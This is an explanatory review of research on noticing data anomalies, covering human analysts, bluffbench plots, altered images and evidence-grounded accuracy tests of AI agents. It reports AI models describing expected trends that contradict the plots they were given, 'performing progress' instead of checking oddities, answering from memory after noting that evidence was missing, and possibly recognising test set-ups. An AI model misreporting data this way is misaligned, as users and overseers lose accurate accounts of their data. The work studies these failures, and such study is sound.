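# Can AI systems notice surprising anomalies in data?

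## What it takes to notice an anomaly, and how often human analysts do

An anomaly in data is an observation that conflicts with what the analyst, human or machine, expected. It may come from a mistake, such as a faulty sensor or a mislabelled column, or from a real effect that nobody predicted. An analyst who overlooks the mistake may publish a false result, and one who overlooks the effect misses a discovery. Scientists, companies and governments now hand part of their data analysis to AI systems, chiefly language models, which have many learned expectations about any dataset. It is an open question how often these systems report what they expected to find instead of what the data contains. Human analysts face the same difficulty, and psychologists and economists have measured how well they handle it.

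*There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors’ biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) describes a World Bank hiring test in which applicants for research posts had to notice an anomaly that nothing in the question pointed to. They were given pupil records from an invented trial, in which some schools fitted their teaching to each pupil's level and others carried on as before, and had to estimate how far the programme raised language scores. They first read the results of real trials of such programmes, all positive, with effects of 0.08 to 0.16 standard deviations. In the file, a score of 99 stood for a missing score, as the accompanying data dictionary stated. An applicant who left the 99s in would find an effect of about +0.15 standard deviations in one of the trial's two states and −0.16 in the other. With the 99s removed, the effect in both states was close to zero.

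An analyst's prior is what they believed before seeing the data. More than 86% of the applicants guessed beforehand that the effect would lie between 0.08 and 0.16, so they shared a fairly definite prior. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek or favour evidence for a belief one already holds. Here it would mean checking one's code after a result of −0.16 but not after +0.15. The opposite error is a false alarm, which means reporting an anomaly where there is none. Any test of noticing has to count false alarms as well as misses, because otherwise an analyst could get a perfect score by querying every column of every file, which would be useless in practice.

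Four steps lead from an anomaly in the data to a changed conclusion: detection, reporting, follow-up and revision. An applicant who runs the regression without looking at the range of the scores fails at detection. One who sees the 99s and finds them strange, but submits the estimate without mentioning them, fails at reporting. One who writes "some scores equal 99" beside the estimate but never opens the data dictionary fails at follow-up. One who learns from the dictionary that 99 means missing but still concludes that the programme works fails at revision.

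When someone doesn't report an anomaly, an observer can't tell from that alone whether they failed to detect it or detected it but didn't report it. Work on human vision suggests that these are different failures. In one experiment in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, 1,278 people counted the bounces of moving objects on a screen while something unexpected appeared. The 417 who said they had noticed nothing still did better than chance, as a group, on questions about the unexpected object's features.

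A language model is a neural network that its developers train first to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and then to follow instructions. Its prior about a dataset is mostly what it learned in that training, for example that tailored teaching tends to help or that people who walk more tend to weigh less. The data reach the model as text or as an image of a plot. An agent is a language model that repeatedly runs code or other tools, receives the output and chooses the next step. The scaffold is the software around the model that prompts it, runs its tools and keeps its history. An agent that computes only an average receives only that average, so it can miss anomalies in the individual values. It could run ten analyses on the World Bank file without the model receiving any of the 99s.

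### How far a prior should resist the data

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should move a belief. In its odds form, for two rival hypotheses A and B and data D, it reads:

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}$$

The odds of A relative to B after seeing the data equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the data are if A is true than if B is true.

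Suppose an analyst is 99% sure that a trend is rising, so the prior odds are 99 to 1 against a falling one. If the data are 1,000 times more likely under a falling trend, the odds become 1,000 to 99, or about 10 to 1, in favour of a falling trend, and its probability goes from 1% to 91%. If the data are only 20 times more likely under a falling trend, the odds still favour a rising one by about 5 to 1, and the analyst can reasonably go on believing in it, with 83% confidence instead of 99%.

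This calculation leaves out the possibility that the file is wrong, which experienced analysts consider early. Suppose the analyst's 99% for a rising trend splits into 97% for a sound file and 2% for a file where somebody has flipped a sign. A flipped sign is as likely as a real fall to produce the odd data, so both explanations gain the same factor of 1,000. After the update, the rising trend in a sound file has a probability of 3%, the flipped sign 65% and the real fall 32%. The analyst still thinks the trend probably rises, but now only because the file is probably corrupt.

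A strong prior can therefore justify doubting odd data, but not leaving the conflict unmentioned. Someone who reads only that "the trend rises, as expected" can't tell that the supplied data show the opposite, and that reader may hold a different prior or know who last edited the file.

### The applicants' results

Few of the World Bank applicants found the 99s. Ferman and Finamor restricted their main analysis to the 805 who had shown on an earlier question that they could run a regression. They randomly assigned each applicant to see first either the state with a spurious positive effect, which was the expected result, or the state with a spurious negative one. Of those who saw the positive effect first, 7.6% dealt with the 99s correctly at that point, compared with about 8.6% of those who saw the negative effect first. Ferman and Finamor had preregistered this comparison, and chance could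 easily produce a gap of one percentage point (p = 0.61). A combined estimate that also used the second state put the gap at 1.4 points, with p close to 0.05, and from this they conclude that people are about 20% more likely to catch an error when it gives a surprising result. They devised that estimate only after running the experiment, so the evidence for confirmation bias here is thin.

The finding that few applicants detected the anomaly is much firmer. By the end of the second question, every applicant who had left the 99s in had estimates showing that the same programme had a clear benefit in one state and an equally clear harm in the other. Roughly nine in ten had still not removed them. Ferman and Finamor judged detection from the submitted estimates, so an applicant who noticed the 99s but did nothing about them counts as a miss.

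### The gorilla in the scatter plot

In a better-known experiment, Yanai and Lercher (2020), in *A hypothesis is a liability*, invented body mass indices and daily step counts for 1,786 men and women so that plotting one against the other drew a waving gorilla. They modeled the experiment on a psychology demonstration in which about half of the people counting basketball passes in a video overlook a person in a gorilla suit. The gorilla in the plot was a planted anomaly, an oddity that experimenters put into data so that they know what there is to find. The experiment also tested unprompted noticing, since nobody told the students analyzing the data to look for anything odd.

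One group of students had three hypotheses to test: that men and women differed in their average number of steps, that steps correlated negatively with body mass index among women, and that this correlation was positive among men. The assignment then asked what else they could conclude. The other group got only the open question. Students could test all three hypotheses without plotting the data, and Yanai and Lercher report that students in the first group very often did not plot it.

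*Your AI can't see gorillas* (2025), a blog post about giving the same data to two chatbots, reports that 119 students received the version with hypotheses and 45 the version without. The published comparison covers far fewer students, and its counts appear in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, a reanalysis by the psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau.

| Instructions | Students who received them | Students in the published comparison | Saw the gorilla |
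|---|---|---|---|
| Three hypotheses, then an open question | 119 | 19 | 5 (26%) |
| Open question only | 45 | 14 | 9 (64%) |

Yanai and Lercher describe the students without hypotheses as almost five times more likely to discover the gorilla. That figure is an odds ratio (4.8, p = 0.034); the percentage of students who discovered the gorilla was about 2.4 times as high in the group without hypotheses. Wagenmakers and Gronau calculated a Bayes factor, which is a likelihood ratio averaged over the possible sizes of the effect. They found the data 5.9 times as likely if hypotheses hinder discovery than if they make no difference. A reader who started at even odds between those two possibilities should now put the probability that hypotheses hinder discovery at about 86%. The Bayes factor drops to 3 if the analysis also allows in advance for hypotheses helping discovery. Wagenmakers and Gronau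 find it plausible that hypotheses hinder discovery and ask for a larger experiment.

The wording of the assignments is another reason for caution. In the versions that *Your AI can't see gorillas* reproduces, only the assignment without hypotheses included the words "Examine the data appropriately! What do you notice?" The students who saw the gorilla more often therefore lacked hypotheses but were also explicitly prompted to look. Students with hypotheses were also more likely to skip the exercise or give up early (odds ratio 2.15 among 44 students, p = 0.21), which could distort the comparison among those who remained.

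In *The data-hypothesis relationship* (2021), Felin, Koenderink and colleagues dispute the premise, arguing that nobody explores data without some expectation of what might be interesting and that even the choice to compute a correlation reflects one. They also deny that missing the gorilla resembles missing a discovery, since a meteorologist loses nothing by overlooking a gorilla-shaped cloud. They compare the experiment to a magician's misdirection, because the experimenter hides something, keeps people busy with another task, and then reveals what they missed. They cite a study in which 83% of radiologists, searching lung scans for nodules, missed an image of a gorilla 48 times the size of a nodule. They say the radiologists would presumably have found it if they had been asked to look for anything unusual.

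Yanai and Lercher (2021) reply in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that the distraction was exactly what they wanted to test. They used the gorilla only to check whether a student had plotted the data, which analysts need to do for ordinary reasons, such as finding clusters and outliers. By "hypothesis" they mean an idea that one sets out to test, and they accuse their critics of stretching the word to cover every expectation. The cloud comparison is also flawed because real step counts do not form a gorilla, so a student who saw it had grounds to conclude that somebody had made up the data and that the three tests were meaningless.

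The two sides also disagreed about a heart current that physiologists described in 1979. It behaved so unexpectedly that the laboratory named it the "funny" current. Yanai and Lercher cite it as a finding that no hypothesis had called for. Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) reply in *Data bias* that the current was strange only against a 1975 model of heart rhythm; many ion channels behave the same way without surprising anyone. Felin's co-authors include Denis Noble, whose colleagues made the recordings.

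Felin and colleagues are right on this last point, because an anomaly is by definition odd only relative to a prior. But the prior determines only what would look odd to an analyst who saw it. The assignment affects which parts of the data the analyst looks at, and the gorilla experiment gives modest evidence that analysts given a list of specific questions look at less of the data.

### Scientists with their own data

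Earlier psychologists had mostly studied abstract puzzles, such as Peter Wason's number task, and concluded that people, including scientists, seek confirming evidence and neglect the rest. For *Puzzles and Peculiarities*, Trickett, Schunn and Trafton instead filmed scientists at their ordinary work. Two astronomers spent 53 minutes examining new optical and radio observations of a ring galaxy. A physicist spent 15 minutes examining the output of a computer model of a laser striking a pellet. He had built the model himself and believed it was correct. The researchers transcribed everything the scientists said, marked each first mention of a feature in the data as expected or anomalous, and counted how often the scientists returned to it.

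The astronomers remarked on 27 features, of which 9 were anomalous, or about one anomaly every six minutes. The physicist remarked on 9, of which 4 were anomalous. While the same image was on the screen, the astronomers returned to an anomaly 7.4 times on average, compared with 1.7 times for an expected feature. The physicist's averages were 5.0 and 1.2. *That's Odd! How Scientists Respond to Anomalous Data*, an earlier analysis of the same sessions by Trickett, Trafton and colleagues, divided the recordings differently and found differences in the same direction. The scientists proposed an explanation for most anomalies within their next ten remarks, but rarely did so for expected features.

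The astronomers were especially persistent with one anomaly, a large mass of hydrogen gas in which no stars seemed to be forming. They changed the contrast, drew two new images, tried and rejected several explanations, and agreed to drop the matter: "Can't ignore it. Yeah, well…Gloss over it." But about twenty minutes after first noticing the gas, they were still returning to it, with four more hypotheses and a plan to model it. The physicist announced that he was finished, then interrupted himself to go back to a growth pattern he had already explained, apparently to his satisfaction, and ended by admitting that he did not understand it. When a peak he expected failed to appear, however, he trusted his expectation, suspected the scale of the display, and adjusted it until the peak became visible.

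These results conflict less with the students' results than they seem to. Yanai and Lercher knew what was in their file, so they could count misses. Trickett and colleagues could record only the anomalies that the scientists mentioned, so their study shows what three experts did after noticing an anomaly but doesn't estimate how many they missed.

The conditions differed as well. The astronomers and the physicist worked from images throughout, whereas a student had to decide to draw one. Over years, the scientists had built up detailed expectations about where hydrogen or a growing mode ought to appear. A student has no comparable sense of how step counts should scatter against body mass. The scientists also had more at stake, because they wanted to understand their own data. *Gorilla im Datennebel* (Triebler, 2020) reports that the students' gorilla came in a set of regular weekly statistics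 exercises, which a student could complete by handing in three p-values. Expertise alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The radiologists who missed the gorilla in their images were experts reading the kind of image they read for a living, but they had been told to look for nodules.

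## Experiments with plots that contradict expectations

In February 2025 the blogger Gohel gave Yanai and Lercher's gorilla data to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Your AI can’t see gorillas* shows only one conversation with each model, and both are long outdated, so the test is mainly of historical interest. Gohel used the open question, without the three hypotheses. GPT-4o drew three plots, including the scatter plot that contains the gorilla, and then described averages, spreads and a weak relationship between steps and body mass. Claude did much the same. When Gohel asked Claude to look closely at its scatter plot, its reply described sharp cutoffs in body mass index at 15 and 32 and in steps at 15,000, which it could have found from the numbers alone.

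Both models did better once Gohel uploaded a picture of the plot. GPT-4o wrote that the points had formed "an artistic pattern". Claude described curves and gaps that real measurements would not produce, and concluded that the data were probably artificial. Neither named the gorilla, but Claude's conclusion was the important thing for an analyst to learn about the file. Claude had probably never received the picture that Gohel first asked it to look at, because it had written that plot as code for a web page and Gohel's browser had drawn it.

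### Plots with a hidden change

Simon Couch and Sara Altman build data-analysis agents at Posit, which makes tools for the statistical programming language R. They found the same failure in agents that do receive the image. In *Agents for correct, transparent, and reproducible data analysis*, Couch and Altman (2026) write that they had asked an agent to plot horsepower against fuel economy only to check that it could see its own plots. They turned that request into a benchmark called bluffbench, which they introduced in *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025). In each test, a user asks for a plot of two variables and a description of what it shows. The model writes the plotting code, receives the finished image and answers.

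The plots come in three conditions. In the "mocked" condition, Couch and Altman alter one of the practice datasets that come with R or its popular add-ons. These datasets appear in many tutorials and therefore in the models' training text. For example, hidden code alters *mtcars*, which lists the horsepower and fuel economy of various cars, by subtracting each car's horsepower from the highest value in the file. The plot then shows fuel economy rising with horsepower, and the most powerful car appears with a horsepower of zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each given a plot like this, and all reported that fuel economy falls as horsepower increases.

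In the "intuitive" condition, the data are new, so a model can't have memorized them, but the column names suggest a relationship that the data lack. In one example, whose code is on the project page for Posit's *bluffbench*, 75 invented students study between 2 and 35 hours a week. Their exam scores are about 62 regardless of hours, except that those who study for 20 to 25 hours score 28 points higher. The noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, so this group of about 11 students scores, on average, seven standard deviations above the rest.

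The "baseline" condition uses ordinary patterns, such as a rising line or a curve, in datasets with uninformative names like *df*, *x* and *y*. It tests whether a model can read a plot when it has little reason to expect any particular result. *LLMs are getting much better at interpreting counterintuitive plots* (Couch and Altman, 2026) reports the first scores for all three conditions.

| Condition | What the model expects | First scores of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
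|---|---|---|
| Mocked (11 plots) | The known trend in a famous dataset | Below 10% |
| Intuitive (13 plots) | The trend that the column names suggest | 50–65% |
| Baseline | Nothing in particular | 67–85% |

Couch and Altman care most about the intuitive condition, because users rarely doctor famous datasets to trick an assistant. In the answers they published for the study-hours plot, all three models mentioned the cluster of high scorers between 20 and 25 hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added that more study went with slightly better scores on average. This claim is defensible, though it resembles the expected answer, because the cluster lies a little to the right of the middle of the plot and the code implies a weak positive correlation of about 0.16. The models did less well on the other plots in this condition, and Couch and Altman judged that a typical data scientist would beat the models'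 roughly even odds of noticing the anomaly.

In January 2026, Altman and Couch checked whether the models were simply bad at reading plots. In *LLMs interpret plots well, until expectations interfere* (2026), they report baseline scores of 92% for Claude Opus 4.5, 85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 100% for GPT-5.2. When they supplied only the finished image, without having the model write the code, the scores were 100%, 87% and 97%, respectively. The same three models mostly failed on plots that contradicted their expectations. For example, none of them ever reported the falling trend in a plot from a diamond price dataset altered so that larger diamonds cost less.

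Altman and Couch conclude that the models can read the plots well enough and that expectation causes the problem. The baseline scores support this conclusion, but the comparison is inexact because the baseline plots contain different data. Plotting the same points with the label "carat" and again with the label "x" would have isolated the effect of the labels. Altman and Couch's attempts to fix the problem provide more direct evidence.

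### Attempts to make models report what they see

Couch and Altman told models to look at the plot and set aside prior knowledge. They also reworded the standing instructions and the description of the plotting tool. They found that these simple fixes made little difference, and then tried four more elaborate remedies, mainly with Claude Opus 4.5.

The first was a private memo in which the model had to describe the plot to itself before answering, as if it knew nothing about the subject, ignoring the axis labels. It could then use all its knowledge in the final answer. The memo raised accuracy to 92% in the intuitive condition, the same as Opus 4.5's score on plots with generic labels, but did not help in the mocked condition.

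Altman and Couch also let the model reason before answering, using up to 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). This too helped in the intuitive condition and not in the mocked one. But they combined it with the memo, so the effect of the reasoning alone can't be determined from this result.

The third remedy placed a second copy of the same model between the plot and the main model. The copy had no access to the conversation and had to describe the visual pattern without regard to the labels. The main model received this description as text. The copy's descriptions were fairly accurate, but the main model's accuracy did not improve in the mocked condition and improved little, if at all, in the intuitive one. In one published case, the copy correctly described a falling trend in the altered diamond data, but the main model read the description and still told the user that price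 rises with size.

The last remedy used a feature of Claude models that lets a developer write the beginning of the model's answer. Altman and Couch began the answer with the second copy's description. Scores rose, but mostly because the automatic grader gave credit for the inserted words. The model mostly ignored the description and sometimes directly contradicted it later in the answer.

The second-copy experiment is the best evidence that the model's expectations caused the errors. The main model received the correct observation in plain words, so a failure to read the plot can't explain its wrong answer. The failure in these runs came after detection, at the reporting or revision step, and the model described a pattern that the plot didn't show. A model that knows the real diamond data has good reason to suspect that the user's file is corrupt, but it could have reported the falling trend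 along with that suspicion.

The memo's different effects also fit this account. Column names such as "study hours" suggest only a typical result, and writing down the visual pattern first was enough to overcome that expectation. With *diamonds* or *mtcars*, however, the model has seen the actual answer many times. Altman and Couch add that a model is more likely to read the altered diamond plot correctly if the user says that the data have changed, which gives it a way to reconcile the plot with its memory.

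An agent told to always ignore labels and background knowledge would avoid some of these errors but make others. An analyst needs to know that a column holds blood pressure to recognise that a value of 900 is impossible. Altman and Couch therefore want models that can use context to check a plot, but also question their own beliefs when the plot contradicts them.

### Dogs with five legs

Altman and Couch note that their result resembles one from research on photographs and drawings. For *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a dog with five legs, an Adidas shoe with four stripes or a chessboard with an extra row. They asked five models neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has. All the models scored 100% on a sample of unaltered pictures. They averaged 17.05% on the altered ones,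 and only 2.12% on animals with an extra leg. Of all answers, 75.7% matched what one would expect of the normal object.

The 17.05% average overstates performance because one of the seven tasks consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where guessing gets about half the answers right. Without that task, the average is 11.4%.

Vo and colleagues also looked for the missing information inside the models. A vision-language model contains an encoder, a network that turns the image into numbers for the language part to use. A simple classifier determined the number of legs from the encoder's output with 95.26% accuracy. The encoder's output therefore contained information about the extra leg, which was lost at some later stage before the answer. This resembles the diamond case, in which an accurate description failed to change what the main model reported.

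Removing the background from the pictures, which makes the subject harder to recognise, raised accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of expected answers from 76% to 35%. Expected answers fell by about 41 percentage points but correct answers rose by only 21, because the other 20 points went to different wrong answers. The models were also mediocre at counting, and their tendency to give the expected answer had masked these ordinary visual errors.

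Attempts to improve accuracy helped as little here as in the mocked condition. Asking models to double-check their answers or to rely only on the image helped marginally, and showing them worked examples of five-legged pumas did not help at all. Some models questioned whether the examples were valid. Longer reasoning raised accuracy on a subset of the questions to about 40%, but accuracy declined as reasoning grew longer still. The model o4-mini could crop and enlarge the image with code, but did so for only 30% of questions.

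One of the tasks is more relevant to data analysis because the expectation comes from the image, not from general knowledge. Vo and colleagues drew grids in which the number of dots or tally marks in each cell followed a regular pattern, then changed a single cell. When asked about that cell, the models were right 22% of the time and gave the number implied by the surrounding cells 43% of the time. The task resembles scanning a long, regular table for one bad entry.

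Newer models do better on such pictures, but they are still far from human performance. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 models, including several released in 2026, on 554 pairs of normal and altered images, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, and 77% of their errors on the altered images were the usual count. Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, scored 96.9% and 47.5%. Humans scored 98.9% and 97.5%, although these scores are based on majority votes of 25 people per image, which conceal individual mistakes. Models overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. They gave the usual count about 65% of the time when the image lacked a part, compared with 22–36% when it had extra parts.

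Alzahrani and colleagues ran these tests with the models' extended reasoning switched off. Turning it on for four models improved accuracy on altered images by 3.8 points. Warning the models that some images were digitally altered added 4.3 points across all 16. The researchers also changed the internal workings of the 14 models with public weights so that they gave more weight to the part of the image that mattered, which improved accuracy by 3.3 points. They argue from this that models have the visual evidence but underuse it. Some of the evidence was evidently available, but most of the errors remained, and the gain is weak support for their conclusion, especially because they chose the best of 12 settings for each model.

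### The rise in bluffbench scores

Progress on plots, in contrast, was fast. The best mocked score in Couch and Altman's chart rose from 9% to 73% in 15 months.

| Model | Released | Mocked score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 33% |
| Gemma 4 26B | March 2026 | 39% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | 67% |
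| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 73% |

The benchmark is small. Couch and Altman ran each of the 11 mocked plots three times in their first study, and every percentage in the table matches a whole number of correct answers out of 33. By that count, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 3 right and Claude Fable 5 got 24, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Fable 5 differ by only two answers. Fable 5's result may understate its ability, because on almost all the plots it failed, a safety filter had mistaken the request for one about sensitive biology and passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

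Couch and Altman doubt how far the improvement extends. They had published the benchmark and several articles about it before the later models appeared, so those models may have learned from their training data that someone flips the horsepower column in *mtcars*. A model may also recognise the set-up as a test and behave differently than in real work. The test is easy to recognise because the model receives one tool and one clean request, with no prior conversation. In real use, the instructions alone can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the plot may come hundreds of turns into a session.

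Posit found some evidence against the memorisation worry while designing a successor. It reports that it first tried the same kind of trick in longer, more realistic sessions, and that this mostly failed to fool current models. It also tried reversing the trick, so that the model altered the data but the plot it received secretly showed the original relationship. Models reliably remarked that their change seemed not to have worked, whereas a model that had merely memorised the altered plots would have described the altered trend. Posit gives no scores for these trials, but they suggest that by mid-2026 the best models could report a plain contradiction between a plot and their expectations.

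Couch and Altman also found that the scaffold matters. On the intuitive condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored higher inside Posit's data-analysis assistant than in the benchmark's bare set-up, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did about equally well in both. The improvement surprised Couch and Altman, who attribute it to some combination of the assistant's instructions but have not separated the effects of each.

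### Subtle artifacts in ordinary sessions

Since an opposite trend no longer fooled the best models, Altman and Couch built bluffbench2 around anomalies that are harder to see. In July 2026, they described a typical case in *AI Newsletter* (Altman and Couch, 2026). A user loads patient data, asks for a few unrelated tables and plots, and then asks for a scatter plot of body mass index against cholesterol. Most of the points form an ordinary cloud, but about thirty lie exactly on a straight line because one study site had no cholesterol measurements and somebody filled the gap with values calculated from a formula. Other plots contain traces of stuck sensors, swapped columns, mixed units, faulty merges of two tables, or repeated measurements that look independent.

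Nothing in the session directs the model to look for a problem. If the model mentions the artifact when it presents the plot, it earns a full point. Otherwise the user asks a follow-up question such as "what do you see in the plot?", and the model earns half a point if it mentions the artifact then. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Fable 5 shared the top score of 16%, and no OpenAI model exceeded 10%.

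Because of the half points, a 16% score could mean that a model noticed 16% of the artifacts unprompted and none afterwards, or that it noticed none unprompted and 33% when the user asked. With any combination of the two, the best models failed to mention at least two thirds of the artifacts, even after a direct question about the plot. That question gave models a second chance to mention any artifact they had seen but thought unimportant.

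Altman and Couch attribute most of these failures to limited vision. When they made an artifact more conspicuous, models usually reported it, so the models were apparently willing to report what they could see clearly. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently caught the artifact in an earlier version of the cholesterol plot, which had about fifty points on the line instead of thirty.

This is reasonable evidence, but less direct than the evidence for expectation in the original benchmark. A denser line is easier to see but also more clearly worth mentioning, so a model that was reluctant to raise problems would show the same improvement. To tell whether the model missed the anomaly or saw it and didn't mention it, one could give the finished image to a fresh copy of the model and ask whether anything looks wrong. Altman and Couch ran such a test for the first bluffbench but describe none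 for the second.

Poor vision also can't explain everything an agent does in a session. These agents can run R code, which would make many of the artifacts easy to find. A stuck sensor repeats one value, for example, and a short calculation would reveal thirty points on a perfect line. Altman and Couch name a second cause, a tendency to "perform progress", meaning that the model acts as though the analysis were going smoothly. In an abstract for a 2026 conference talk, Posit's researchers similarly describe current models as optimised to finish tasks rather than to slow down when something seems off. If they are right, a model with better vision would notice more artifacts but might still not check the ones it was unsure about.

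In their records of the sessions, for example, models sometimes added a fitted line with a shaded error band to a scatter plot when the user had asked only for the points. Nearly every model noticed fewer artifacts in plots where it had added the line. Claude Fable 5 caught about a quarter of the artifacts in plots without a fitted line and none in plots with one. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught about a quarter without the line and less than a tenth with it.

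The models chose when to draw the line, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. They may have drawn it mostly on plots whose artifacts were hard to see anyway. But the line itself could plausibly make artifacts harder to notice. A thick line through the middle of the cloud can hide points underneath it, and in the cholesterol example those could be the points that reveal the problem. The line also summarises the data as a single trend before anyone has looked at them, much as the three hypotheses may have led Yanai and Lercher's students to calculate correlations without drawing a plot. An instruction to plot the raw points first would be easy to test.

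Altman and Couch report no human scores for either benchmark, though they estimate that any human would ace the original and that an attentive analyst would excel at the new one. Roughly nine in ten of the World Bank applicants left the 99s in their data, which is a reason to doubt the second estimate. The scoring Altman and Couch describe also has no penalty for false alarms.

Few scores exist for later models. In August 2026, Posit (2026) reported scores of 16.35% for the leading models and 13.46% for Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights. These percentages would fit 52 graded sessions, in which case Kimi K3 trailed by the equivalent of one and a half sessions. Posit also said that Gemini 3.6 Flash had performed well but gave no score for it.

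The public bluffbench2 scores predate Gemini 4 and GPT-6, which are better at reading charts in general. On Surge AI's *Chartography*, a test of specialised professional charts such as survival curves and contour maps, Gemini 4 Argon scores 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra 71%, compared with 45% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If limited vision is the main obstacle in bluffbench2, the newer models should score well above 16% on it. But the older models give some reason to expect a smaller gain. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 46.2% on Chartography, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its predecessor, Fable 5, tied for first place on bluffbench2, while OpenAI's models came last. The comparison is loose because the model versions may not match exactly, but skill at answering questions about a chart doesn't seem to guarantee that a model will notice anomalies it wasn't asked about.

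## Experiments that remove or reverse the evidence in a dataset

Anyone who looked at Posit's altered plots could catch the models that misdescribed them, because their answers were wrong. A model that ignores the data is much harder to catch when the expected answer is right. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 5.5 a file from a study of the human hamstring tendon, which recorded how active each gene was in thousands of individual cells. The agent had to choose which of four genes identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The correct answer was PECAM1, which Zhang and Li had deleted from the file. The agent wrote that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" but still answered PECAM1, calling it "the only option left", and received full marks.

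Zhang and Li call this "noticing without acting", meaning that the agent's observations reflect the edit but its answer does not. The agent noticed that the gene was missing and reported this in the evidence statement accompanying its answer. It is harder to say whether the agent failed at revision, because PECAM1 is the right gene and the question gave the agent no way to decline to answer.

### Three edits to each dataset

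Zhang and Li wanted to measure evidence grounding, meaning whether an answer changes when the evidence for it in the supplied data is removed or reversed. For each question, they chose in advance a reference statistic, a calculation that identifies the option the data support. For the tendon question, this was each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. PECAM1 had the largest difference of the four genes. They then made three edited versions of the file.

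| Edit | Change to the tendon file | Answer the data now support | What an agent that relies on the data should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | Cells and genes reordered, cells and donors renamed | PECAM1 | Give the same answer |
| Withdrawal | PECAM1 deleted | None | Change its answer or say that the data can't decide |
| Flip | Values of PECAM1 and PAX7 exchanged in every cell | PAX7 | Answer PAX7 |

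Other questions needed different edits. For a question about the most common cell type, for example, the flip discarded cells of that type until another type outnumbered them.

Zhang and Li recomputed the reference statistic on every edited file, including the raw counts stored in it, and accepted a version only if the result was as intended. They also removed traces of their editing by passing every file, edited or not, through the same program. During development, one agent had discovered a swap from a file name left in the header of a compressed file, and some files contained precomputed summaries that still reflected the original values.

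The experiment needed edited files because a run on the original data can't show that the answer came from the data. The paper states this as a proposition that, for any run on the original file, two possible agents would produce exactly that run but respond differently to some edit. The proof starts with any run that ends in PECAM1. One agent that could have produced it would switch to PAX7 after the flip, and another would answer PECAM1 whatever the file contained. Both agents take the same steps and give the same answer on the original file, so a grader who sees only that run must give them the same score.

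The proof is simple and allows any imaginable agent, even a contrived one. Reading an agent's trace is still useful, because a trace in which the agent never opens the file is good evidence that the answer came from somewhere else. But a careful-looking trace can't prove that the answer came from the file, and Opus 5.5 produced one like that on the unedited tendon file.

### Evidence-grounded accuracy

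Zhang and Li's main measure, evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA), combines three runs of the same agent on the same question. Write *E* for the original data, *E*<sub>w</sub> for the data after withdrawal and *E*<sub>f</sub> for the data after the flip. The agent's answer on a file is *a*, the benchmark's official answer is *c*\*, and the answer that the flipped data support is *c*′. Then:

$$\mathrm{EGA} = \Pr\Big[\,a(E)=c^{*}\ \text{ and }\ \big(a(E_w)\neq a(E)\ \text{ or }\ \mathrm{flag}(E_w)\big)\ \text{ and }\ a(E_f)=c'\,\Big]$$

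An agent earns credit only if it answers correctly on the original file and responds correctly when the evidence changes. When the evidence is removed, the agent must change its answer or explicitly state that the data do not support one. When the evidence is reversed, it must give the answer that the reversed evidence supports.

Zhang and Li ran 16 such sets on the tendon question. The agent answered PECAM1 on the original file in all 16, so accuracy was 100%. In three sets, all from Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent flagged the missing gene after the withdrawal and switched to PAX7 after the flip. In two sets from GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent still answered PECAM1 after the withdrawal, without flagging the missing gene, but switched to PAX7 after the flip. Zhang and Li call this pattern elimination, since an agent can reject the other three genes as markers of other cell types. In the remaining 11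 sets, including all three from Opus 5.5, the agent answered PECAM1 every time, as an agent relying on memory would. Only the three Haiku sets count as grounded in the evidence, so evidence-grounded accuracy was 3 out of 16, or 19%.

Opus 5.5 got no credit on this measure for remarking that the gene was missing, because it rated the data as partially supporting its answer and only an outright declaration counts as a flag. An agent that switched from PECAM1 to another gene after the deletion would meet the withdrawal condition without a flag, even though its new answer would be worse. Zhang and Li therefore also report a strict version that requires the flag.

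### Results for six agents

The questions came from BAISBench, a benchmark of 193 multiple-choice questions about the findings of published single-cell studies. A reference statistic could determine the answer to 22 of them, and Zhang and Li dropped four because the original data did not support the official answer. They added four problems with synthetic data from a genetics benchmark, GeneBench-Pro. They tested three Claude models in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, two GPT models in OpenAI's Codex CLI, and Claude Sonnet 5 again in Biomni, a scaffold for biomedical research. None of the agents had web access. Each worked on every version three times, except Biomni, which ran once per version.

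| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Flagged the withdrawal | Followed the flip | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 41% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 31% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 31% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 31% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 37% | 63% | 35% |
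| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 28% | 67% | 39% |

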